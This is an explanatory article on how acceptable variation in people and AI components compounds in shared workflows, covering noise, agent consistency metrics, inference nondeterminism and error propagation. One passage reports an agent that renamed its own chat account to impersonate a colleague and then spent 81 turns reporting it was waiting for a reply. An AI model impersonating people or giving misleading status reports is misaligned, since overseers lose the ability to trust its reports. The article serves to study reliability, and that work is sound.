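# How acceptable variation in people and AI components adds up in a shared workflow, and how early testing finds it

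## What does it mean for a workflow of people and AI to be consistent?

A workflow is a sequence of steps that ends in one result, such as a diagnosis or a loan decision. In a growing number of workplaces, people carry out some of the steps and AI systems carry out the rest. Each person or AI system doing one step is a component. Organisations usually approve components one at a time, judging an AI system on its test results and a person on training and past performance. Approving each component does not show whether the whole workflow gives good results, or whether it would give the same patient or customer the same result on another day with other staff. Psychologists, measurement scientists and medical regulators have each worked on parts of these two questions, mostly under different names.

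### A referral workflow

A hypothetical clinic screens people with diabetes for damage to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A technician photographs the eye. An AI system scores the photograph from 0 to 100, and a higher score means more signs of disease. A nurse then looks at the score, the photograph and the patient's notes. The workflow's result is the nurse's decision on whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist.

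The technician and the nurse are both operators, meaning anyone who supplies input to the AI, acts on its output or supervises it. The technician, who may never see a score, is easy to forget. But the AI's only input is what the technician gives it, so a test on someone else's photographs leaves out the technician's work.

Every component has an acceptance limit, the most error or deviation it can show and still pass its own test. Suppose the clinic accepts a technician if at least 95 photographs in 100 are sharp enough to read, an AI system if each score falls within 10 points of the score that a panel of specialists gave the same photograph, and a nurse if at least 90 of 100 training cases are decided correctly. Limits like these have to allow some error, and someone has to choose how much. Microsoft Research's *AI Models vs. AI Systems* describes a model that predicts whether patients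 in online therapy for depression and anxiety will improve. The developers called its accuracy of 87% acceptable, but they also pointed out that overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error. A wrong forecast of improvement may deprive a patient of extra help, while a wrong forecast of no improvement mostly wastes staff time, and a developer can trade one kind of error for the other without changing the overall accuracy.

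### Bias and variation

Bias is the average error, and variation is the scatter of errors around that average. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, call variation "noise" and explain the difference using teams at a shooting range. One team's shots land close together but well to one side of the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Another team's shots land all around the bull's-eye, with no obvious cause.

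Numbers make the difference easier to work with. The clinic is choosing between two AI systems, A and B, and tries both on a photograph that the specialists scored at 50. Each system scores the same photograph five times. (Some AI systems do give different answers to identical input, for reasons that come up below.)

| | Five scores | Errors | Bias | Variation (standard deviation) | Average squared error |
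|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 56, 55, 57, 56, 56 | +6, +5, +7, +6, +6 | +6 | 0.6 | 36.4 |
| System B | 59, 43, 44, 54, 50 | +9, −7, −6, +4, 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 36.4 |

The last column shows the average squared error, a common way to put total error into one number. It equals bias squared plus variation squared, a rule given by Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024) in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a commentary on cancer radiotherapy. System A's total is 36 from bias and 0.4 from variation, while all of system B's 36.4 comes from variation.

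So the two systems have the same total error, and both pass the clinic's limit on this photograph because neither is ever more than 10 points out. They can still lead to different decisions about the patient. Suppose the AI raises an alert when the score is above 52, and the nurse refers everyone with an alert. This patient's correct score is 50, so the right decision is not to refer. The nurse wrongly refers the patient all five times with system A, but only twice with system B. If the threshold is 45 instead, the right decision is to refer, and system A leads to that decision every time while system B still leads to the wrong one twice. Which system is better depends on how the next step uses the score, and neither system's own test covers that step.

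### Where the variation comes from

A workflow is consistent to the extent that the same case gets the same result each time, whichever person or AI handles it. People who study measurement divide consistency into repeatability and reproducibility. NIST (1994), the American standards institute, defines repeatability as the agreement between successive results under the same conditions, with the same observer and instrument and only a short time between measurements. Reproducibility is the agreement when some condition changes, and NIST says that a valid statement of reproducibility must specify which one. This rule is useful for workflows because a claim that the clinic's referrals are consistent means little unless we know whether the nurse, the day or the photograph changed between decisions.

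Operators differ from one another in more than one way. Some nurses refer patients more readily than others overall, which Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, call level noise. Nurses also differ case by case. One may be cautious in general but relaxed about younger patients, while a colleague is the opposite. Sibony and Sunstein call this pattern noise and say it is the largest source of disagreement in many situations. It is harder to notice because two nurses can refer the same share of patients but disagree about which ones, so comparing referral rates reveals only level noise.

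A single operator also varies from day to day, with tiredness, mood or hurry. Sibony and Sunstein call this occasion noise. The medical review *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* uses "intra-rater reliability" for one person's consistency over time and "inter-rater reliability" for agreement between people. To measure intra-rater reliability, the clinic would have to show a nurse the same case twice, far enough apart that the nurse does not recognise it. Ordinary records rarely contain such repeats, so a clinic that never sets them up probably won't know how large this variation is.

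AI agents, systems built on language models that carry out tasks in several steps, can produce different outcomes when they repeat the same task. Sibony and Sunstein wrote that algorithms are noise-free because the same input should produce the same output, which is true of a simple scoring rule but not of these agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on two sets of tasks, five times per task. Outcomes changed between runs even though they set the control for random word choice to zero where the provider allowed it. They attributed the changes to factors such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the load on shared servers. They score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, then average the scores over all tasks. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36, and an even split would give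 0.

A workflow can produce different results for the same patient even if its AI system always gives the same score to the same image file. A second photograph taken a minute later may get a different score because the patient blinked or the technician moved the camera. To the patient, both photographs are the same case. The clinic's log would show the AI's score changing, although the variation came from how the photographs were taken.

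### Consistent and wrong

By the formula of Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that fails a task five times out of five also gets a perfect score of 1. The score is correct because consistency compares results with each other, whereas accuracy compares them with the truth. Kahneman and colleagues compare measuring consistency to looking at the back of a target, where the bull's-eye is hidden but anybody can see whether the holes are close together. The clinic can therefore measure consistency with cases whose true diagnosis nobody knows. However, *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* relays the argument that scatter shows there is error somewhere, but a lack of scatter does not show that there is none.

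When System A's threshold is 52 and nurses refer whenever they see an alert, every nurse makes the same wrong referral for the patient from the table, whatever the day. Before the AI was introduced, the nurses might have disagreed about this patient, and some of them would have been right. An organisation that tracked only agreement between staff would record the change as an improvement.

### Joint performance and complementarity

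Joint performance is the performance of people and AI working together, measured on the final result. In the clinic it could be the share of patients for whom the referral decision is right. Complementarity is a stricter idea: joint performance better than that of the person alone and of the AI alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual formal version, which in terms of error rates reads

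error of the team < min(error of the person, error of the AI).

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call complementarity "synergy" and use "augmentation" for the weaker result in which the team beats the person alone. They illustrate the difference with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who changed the task but kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same. In sorting pictures of birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%, so the team achieved complementarity. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the AI alone was still more accurate than the team. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task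 are also better at judging when to overrule the AI, but the experiments did not test this.

The hotel result is closer to the average. Across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams of people and AI generally beat people working alone but did somewhat worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Those experiments predate current AI systems, and their results varied widely. There is more recent evidence of complementarity in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), where people who made stock decisions with a language model did about 10% better than the best result without that collaboration. Both the people and the language model already had the output of a conventional optimisation method to work from, so the experiment measured the gain from adding a person to a language model, or a language model to a person, on top of that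 method.

### When every part passes

The central problem is that every component can pass its own test while the final result fails. In the clinic, the technician's photographs are sharp 95 times in 100, the AI stays within 10 points of the specialists, and the nurse got 90 training cases right. The clinic may still refer the wrong people, even though nobody has broken a rule and no component's record shows the fault. Perhaps the nurse trained on cases without an AI score and decides differently when one is on the screen. Perhaps the AI was tested on photographs from a better camera, or the small errors allowed for each component are in the same direction and add up.

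Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured a gap of this kind in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be involved and what to do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. Participants using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

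The transcripts show that the workflow lost accuracy both before and after the AI's step. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Many participants then did not carry the correct suggestion into their final answer. The models' exam results did not reveal this problem. The models typically passed on questions from medical licensing exams, where the pass mark is about 60%, and in several cases they scored above 80% while participants using them scored below 20%. The parallel with the clinic is only partial, because these models are now old and the participants were members of the public who had no test to pass. But the models alone were already close to the maximum score at naming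 conditions, so a more knowledgeable model would have had little room to improve on that part.

The same thing can happen between two AI components. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes smart glasses that tell blind children who is around them. The developers combined a leading model for locating people in an image with a face recogniser that had earlier shown more than 90% accuracy. The combination recognised 10% of the people in realistic data, where they did not always face the camera.

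### Why approval goes component by component

Cost is probably the main reason components are tested separately. A clinic with 20 technicians, 30 nurses and two versions of the AI has 52 components to test but 1,200 possible combinations, and each software update adds 600 more. Another reason is that the company that sells the AI tests it before knowing who will use it, and may not have built all of it. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (IMDRF, 2025), a set of principles from an international forum of medical device regulators, notes that medical products may contain general-purpose models from outside the manufacturer. Inside the clinic, the people who buy software and the people who train nurses often work in different departments, and it may be nobody's job to check how the software and the training fit together.

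Research often studies AI apart from the people who work with it. *From Models to Systems*, a teaching text on machine learning in software products, says most education and research in the field focuses narrowly on the model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) says much evaluation research still does the same. In the review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, 13 reports met the three criteria for how a system operates, but only two evaluated nurses and AI in live work.

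The principles of IMDRF, a forum of medical device regulators, call for assessing the human-AI team in its intended setting rather than the device in isolation. Some manufacturers already do part of this. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* lists products approved in Japan for which doctors read the same kind of material with and without the AI. In one such study, 44 doctors raised their sensitivity, the share of real findings they caught, from 73.6% to 78.4% with the AI's help. This tests augmentation, in Vaccaro and colleagues' sense, but it starts from finished recordings, so in the eye clinic it would cover the nurse's step and leave out the technician's.

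## How much do AI systems and people vary on their own?

A clinic that wants to know how much its referrals vary can start by measuring each component separately. It can check how often the AI gives a different answer to the same request, and how often a nurse disagrees with a colleague or with her own decision a month earlier. Researchers have studied variation in AI systems mainly by running the same test tasks many times, and in people mainly by giving identical cases to many professionals.

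### Why one model gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same request should give the same answer.

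An AI model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when it is set to always pick the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from an AI company, traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 again gives 1,000. If the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many requests it processes together, which depends on how busy it is. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the last digits of a token's score. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that can change which one the model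 picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

The company tested this with Qwen3-235B, an open model, at temperature zero. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different texts, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. When the engineers fixed the order of addition regardless of load, all 1,000 texts were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the fix slows the system by an average of about 34% in its own version and 61.5% in the original. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy and answer length at temperature zero also changed across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Different texts can contain the same decision, so counting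 them gives only an upper limit on the variation that a clinic would care about.

Users also word the same request differently. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of every task and compared agents' accuracy on the paraphrases and the originals. In separate tests, they gave tools a 20% chance of failing and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. Most agents handled failing tools and new formats well, but several lost accuracy when only the wording changed. They lost more on open-ended web research than on customer service, where an agent has fewer actions to choose from and a slight misreading does less damage.

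Harsher changes to the environment make AI systems fail some tasks consistently, as well as making their results vary more. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), the five strongest models solved 92.9% of tasks in a clean environment and 46.3% once it contained hazards. Thirteen models attempted each task four times. For all of them, tasks they could no longer solve at all accounted for more of the drop than tasks they now solved only sometimes. A single run per task could not have separated these two kinds of loss.

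### Measuring consistency over repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues score outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's probability of succeeding at a task. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

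Many other studies use pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p, this is p^k. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.

| Success rate p | Outcome consistency | pass^5 (all five succeed) | pass@5 (at least one succeeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3% | 97% |
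| 0.9 | 0.64 | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

As the top row shows, pass^k depends on accuracy as well as consistency. A high pass@5 is useful if somebody checks every attempt and keeps a good one, but it is of little use if the agent acts before anyone checks, for example by sending a refund.

Average accuracy cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. One always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the rest, so its outcome consistency is 1 and its pass^5 is 60%. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so its outcome consistency is 0.04 and its pass^5 is about 8%. An organisation can avoid giving the first agent the 40 tasks it fails, but it can't do the same with the second, which is equally likely to fail on any task.

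Both measures need repeated runs, and a small number of runs distorts them differently. Researchers usually estimate pass^k by counting combinations. If an agent succeeds in five of six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and five of those choices contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is one third. Outcome consistency comes out too high when there are few runs. An agent with a true success rate of 0.5 should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures, and the expected score is 0.2.

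An agent can also reach the same result by different routes on different runs. Rabanser and colleagues call the similarity of these routes trajectory consistency and measure it in two ways. One compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other counts the edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose an agent handles a refund by searching, opening the order, checking the policy and paying, but on the next run checks the policy before opening the order. The mix of actions is identical, so the distribution score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of four steps, so the sequence score is 0.5. Agents in the study scored much better on the mix than on the order. Variation in the order matters to anyone who has to audit the work, even when the refund is correct.

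Resource consistency covers money, time and calls to other software. For each resource, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average these ratios, and the score is e raised to the negative of that average. If the standard deviation is half the mean for every resource, the score is 0.61. Costs were noticeably less predictable on web research than on customer service.

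### Has consistency kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA consisted of 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

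Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while reliability improved only a little. Reliability here is an average of consistency, robustness to the kinds of changes described above, and predictability, which reflects how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely noticeable on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to attempt a task.

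Some of the lag may come from how consistency is measured. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, it has improved, but its outcome consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. The score rises again only as the agent's success rate climbs above 50%. The study also used only one agent program for each benchmark, and 26 tasks is a small sample. Its result still shows that a more accurate model is not necessarily more consistent.

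### What makes a computer-use agent unreliable?

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They changed one thing at a time to find out why an agent's results vary between attempts. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but about 36% in all ten. It therefore solved roughly two in five tasks on some attempts and failed them on others.

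Random token choice was a likely cause of the variation, so the researchers removed it from three smaller models by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the order of addition. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Each model still solved more tasks in an average run than it solved in all three runs. Evidently, a deterministic model can still give different results in a live environment, where the screen may differ slightly between runs.

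The researchers tried cosmetic changes to the screen, clearer instructions, and feedback from a simulated user after a failed attempt with larger models. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
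| Feedback and up to five retries | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Ambiguous instructions had a larger effect than cosmetic changes for all three models. A vague request may have two reasonable readings, one of which the grader rejects, and an agent may choose differently on different days. But the researchers consulted the grading program when they wrote the clearer instructions, and the simulated user also had information from the grader. Real users rarely know exactly what will count as success, so the gains in the table are probably near the upper end of what clearer requests can achieve.

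Agents also varied in their plans. Starting from the clearer instructions, the researchers drew a plan from earlier attempts, gave it to the agent, and refined it after another round. GPT-5 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi from 38.2% to 42.4%, but Claude fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. A standard plan therefore helps only if it suits the agent. The researchers suspect their method missed some of the changes Claude made through code.

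### The newest models

The steadiest results come from short, clear tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models elementary questions, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. Its estimated chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, 16 answers in all, averaged 92.4% across families.

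Repeating a question made almost no difference for this model. Its chance of getting at least one of four answers right was 97.9%, and its chance of getting all four right was 97.5%. Most of its shortfall came from questions it failed every time, although it could answer their near-copies. Across all the models, about half the shortfall on families came from such consistent failures and half from answers that changed between runs, and rerunning one question would reveal only the changing answers.

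Small differences in accuracy became large ones under the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on families. Refusals to answer accounted for about 4 points of Claude's loss. The test included only questions that at least one of several earlier models got wrong, so these percentages do not apply to everyday questions.

Longer work produces more variation. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and checked the resulting database records.

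| Model | Average success per run | Success in all 20 runs | Share of successes from tasks it always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

The last column divides the third by the second. Most of Claude Opus 5's successes came on tasks it could repeat reliably, whereas most of the other two models' successes came on tasks they sometimes failed. Some of this variation may come from the simulated customer, whose replies could differ between runs.

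*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found much less variation. The researchers work at Postman, which makes tools for connecting software, and they tested 19 models five times each on 467 tasks of that kind. For the leading models, the rate of success in all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below the average success rate, while for the small GPT-5.4-mini it was 26.3 points below. Succeeding in all five runs is easier than succeeding in all 20, and here the agents dealt with a simulated program that responded in a fixed way instead of a talking customer. The researchers also made sure that agents could discover every requirement from the documentation or an error message. Given how clearer instructions affected computer-use agents, that may explain a good part of the difference.

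AI systems are less consistent on professional tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran 108 long tasks five times with each of five agent set-ups and graded every result as pass, partial or fail. Depending on the set-up, 18% to 46% of tasks had results in more than one category. In programming, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on more tasks than GPT-6 Astra (47 against 36), but earned it in all five runs on fewer (9 against 15). Which model is better depends on whether the next person in the workflow can try several answers and pick one.

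### Noise audits: many professionals, identical cases

In a noise audit, many professionals judge the same cases independently. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe one at an insurance company. Managers wrote realistic cases, and underwriters, who set prices, each chose a premium. For every pair of underwriters, the auditors divided the difference between the two premiums by the average of the two. Executives had expected differences of about 10%, but the median was 55%, as when one underwriter asks for $9,500 and another for $16,700. Among the staff who estimate the cost of claims, the median was 43%. A customer's price depended heavily on which underwriter was free that day. The company had not noticed because each customer normally sees one underwriter and one price.

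An older study makes it possible to separate different kinds of variation. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy and colleagues (1981) asked 208 US federal judges to sentence the offenders in 16 hypothetical cases. The judges all agreed on whether to impose prison in only three cases. In one case, the average prison term was 1.1 years and the longest was 15 years.

For example, suppose three nurses in the eye clinic rate the urgency of the same two patients from 0 to 100.

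| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Nurse's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Nurse B | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Nurse C | 70 | 50 | 60 |

Nurses A and B differ by 20 points on both patients, which is level noise. Nurse C's average lies between theirs, but C ranks the patients in the opposite order, which is pattern noise. If nurse A saw patient 1 again next month and gave 50 instead of 40, the change would be occasion noise. Telling nurses how their averages compare may reduce level noise but would do little about pattern noise.

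Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein put the judges' average sentence at 7.0 years and the standard deviation between judges on the same case at 3.4 years. Level noise, which comes from some judges being harsher or more lenient in general, had a standard deviation of 2.4 years. So did pattern noise, which comes from judges reacting differently to particular cases. As with bias and variation, the squares add up (2.4² + 2.4² is about 3.4²), so each source accounts for half of the squared disagreement. Each judge saw each case only once, so the pattern figure also includes any occasion noise. The cases were also written, with no defendant present, which may have made the judges differ more or less than they would in court.

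### One expert, the same case twice

*Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort* (Grimstad and Jørgensen, 2007) measured occasion noise. Over three months, seven experienced software professionals estimated the hours needed for 60 tasks, six of which appeared twice. A person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average. The exact figure is uncertain with only seven people and six repeated tasks, but an effect this large is hard to dismiss.

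Fingerprint examiners were more consistent than software estimators. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners on 25 pairs of prints each after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same person and 90.1% of their decisions that they did not. Most changes were to "inconclusive". Examiners were almost perfectly repeatable on some pairs and very unreliable on others. Examiners choose from a few categories and many cases are clear, whereas a software estimator can name any number of hours, which probably explains much of the difference in consistency.

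A rough conversion puts these figures on the same scale as the AI results. For a yes-or-no decision, the chance that two independent runs agree is (1 + outcome consistency) ÷ 2. Agreement of 90% corresponds to an outcome consistency of about 0.8. The conversion is approximate for fingerprints because examiners had more than two options. The converted figures also don't show whether examiners are better or worse than an AI agent, because the work is entirely different.

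### What an average hides

Variation between repeated runs of one AI system on the same case corresponds to occasion noise. Level and pattern noise need several judges, so they appear among AI systems only when an organisation uses more than one model, or more than one version. A clinic that uses a single AI system for a step has no level noise at that step, but if the system is too cautious, it is too cautious with every patient, which is a bias. An AI's occasion noise is also much easier to measure than a person's, because the clinic can run the same case 20 times in a morning, while a fair retest of a nurse may take months.

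People and models also make more errors on different kinds of questions. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 candidate questions. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions, at 76%, and most accurate on pictures, at 84%. Models were most accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions, at 98%, and least accurate on pictures, at 83%. The two groups' percentages come from different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. If a nurse and an AI had similar overall scores, we could therefore infer little from those scores about which patients either of them gets wrong.

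An average over many cases hides pattern noise and occasion noise because the ups and downs cancel. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 varied the most of the models tested when it repeated the same task (a standard deviation of 16.9 points), yet its overall score was the most stable from run to run (±0.4). Level noise shows up in each person's average, but a manager who looks only at the whole team's average will not see it.

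A longer test does not solve this. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task will score about 90% on a test of 100 tasks, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 10,000 tasks, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.3 points and the score looks very dependable. But each patient still has a one-in-ten chance of a wrong result, and two attempts on the same patient would disagree 18% of the time.

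## How can steps that each meet their limit add up to a bad result?

The final result depends on both how much each component varies and how the steps connect. An error at one step can spoil everything after it. Small deviations can add up, two checks can miss the same case, and a few slow cases can hold up all the others. The simplest formulas for these effects treat errors as independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Errors are correlated when they fall on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Correlation can make the final result better or worse, depending on how the steps connect.

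### Steps in series

Suppose each of the clinic's three steps goes right for 95% of patients, and a referral is right only if all three steps go right. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the workflow is right for 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7% of patients. It is therefore wrong for about one patient in seven, compared with one in 20 for each step.

If each of a workflow's n steps succeeds with probability p, the whole workflow succeeds with probability pⁿ, so long workflows can fail often even when every step is reliable. For example, a workflow of 69 steps that each succeed 99% of the time fails slightly more often than it succeeds. *GraphFlow* (2026) applies the formula to a clinical workflow in which 97.08% of calls to other systems succeeded. Five such calls would all succeed about 86% of the time, and ten about 74%.

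For steps in series, independent errors are close to the worst case. If the clinic's three kinds of error never fell on the same patient, 15% of patients would get a wrong result. If they always fell on the same patients, only 5% would. The workflow's success rate must therefore lie between 85% and 95%, and the figure for independent errors, 85.7%, is near the bottom. Positive correlation raises the success rate because errors in one patient's photograph, score and referral together produce only one wrong result.

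The result can fall below 85% if components do worse in the workflow than in their own tests. The workflow's exact success rate is the technician's success rate, times the AI's success rate on photographs the technician got right, times the nurse's success rate on cases where both earlier steps went right. The clinic never measured the last two rates because it tested each component separately. If photographs that are barely sharp enough to pass lower the AI's and the nurse's rates to 90% each, the workflow is right for 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 77% of patients, even though every component is still certified.

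Measurements on AI agents have found departures from the formula in both directions. In tests by Wan and colleagues, models passed chains of 20 subtasks 33 percentage points more often than the product of their success rates on the individual subtasks. Some of that gap probably comes from counting steps that did not matter, since later subtasks seldom needed a result from earlier ones and a successful run typically took only 14 calls. Failures were also concentrated in delivering the answer. Excluding chains that no model passed, 77% of failing runs left the records in the correct final state and went wrong only in that delivery.

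*Planner-as-Router* (2026) reports the opposite. Its system divides a job into steps and assigns them to stronger or cheaper models. When strong models did every step, multiplying their separate accuracies predicted success in 43.1% of jobs, but the actual rate was 27.8%. With a mix of models, the prediction was 77.5% and the actual rate 25.0%. The separate accuracies came from a pilot of only 21 tasks, and the paper acknowledges a confound in the comparison, so this is much weaker evidence than the results of Wan and colleagues. Still, pⁿ is not a lower limit on the success rate.

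Errors also spread from step to step, so a count of failing steps is misleading. In the workflows that *AgentEval* (2026) examined, 63% of failing steps failed because of an error in an earlier step. A manager who retrained whoever was responsible for each failing step would spend most of the effort on steps where the problem didn't start.

### When later steps repair earlier errors

The formula pⁿ assumes that every error stays in the workflow. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a ten-stage AI system for reviewing medical research, calculates that 95% accuracy per stage would give only 60% overall, but explains that this is too pessimistic because people check the work at several points and some errors do not spread. For example, a study that the system wrongly leaves out is missing from the review, but its absence does not make the system misread the other studies.

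To repair an error, somebody has to notice it and then undo it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, and nothing in the workflow made it check whom it had asked.

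Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several AI agents work together. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, long before its effects became obvious. In 72% of the runs, information contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. A language model did the classification. Because the sample contains only failures, the figures describe how repair fails but can't be used to estimate how often it works.

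A check can also do damage. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the success rate of a step followed by an imperfect check:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

Here p is the step's success rate without the check, c is the share of errors that the check flags, and r is the share of flagged errors that somebody then fixes. f is the share of correct results that the check flags by mistake, and b is the share of those false alarms that end with somebody spoiling a correct result. The check helps only if (1 − p)cr is larger than pfb.

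Suppose a step is right 95% of the time, and a check catches 80% of its errors and repairs 80% of those it catches. The check then repairs 64% of all errors, which adds 3.2 points to the step's success rate. If it also flags 5% of correct results, and one in five of those false alarms does harm, the rate falls by about 1 point. The net success rate is 97.25%, and three such steps in series succeed 92.0% of the time, compared with 85.7% without the checks. But if each check flags 20% of correct results, it spoils more results than it repairs, and the three steps succeed only 84.1% of the time.

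An improvement in the AI can also make a check do more harm than good. With the original 5% false-alarm rate, the same check on a step that is already right 99% of the time adds 0.64 percentage points of accuracy and removes 0.99. A clinic that upgrades its AI and keeps its checking procedure may therefore lose a little of the accuracy it gained. The paper also predicts that checks help most in long chains, but its data do not test this cleanly.

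When people and AI correct errors together, they also work in a series of steps. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. In the basic version, the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so together they remove 64%. If either rate falls to 60%, the share drops to 48%. With either rate at 60%, 17 jurisdictions met the target when reviewers looked only at flagged cases. When they also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 jurisdictions met it with the weaker AI and 24 with the less successful reviewers, because the ordinary reviews could find errors the AI had missed.

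An agent can fix an error and still produce a wrong result. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) followed agents through business spreadsheet tasks in which they had made at least one mistake. MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fixed a mistake in similar shares of the financial modeling tasks, 47% and 50%, but MiniMax produced a correct final spreadsheet in only 9% of these tasks, compared with 45% for Claude.

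### Small deviations that add up

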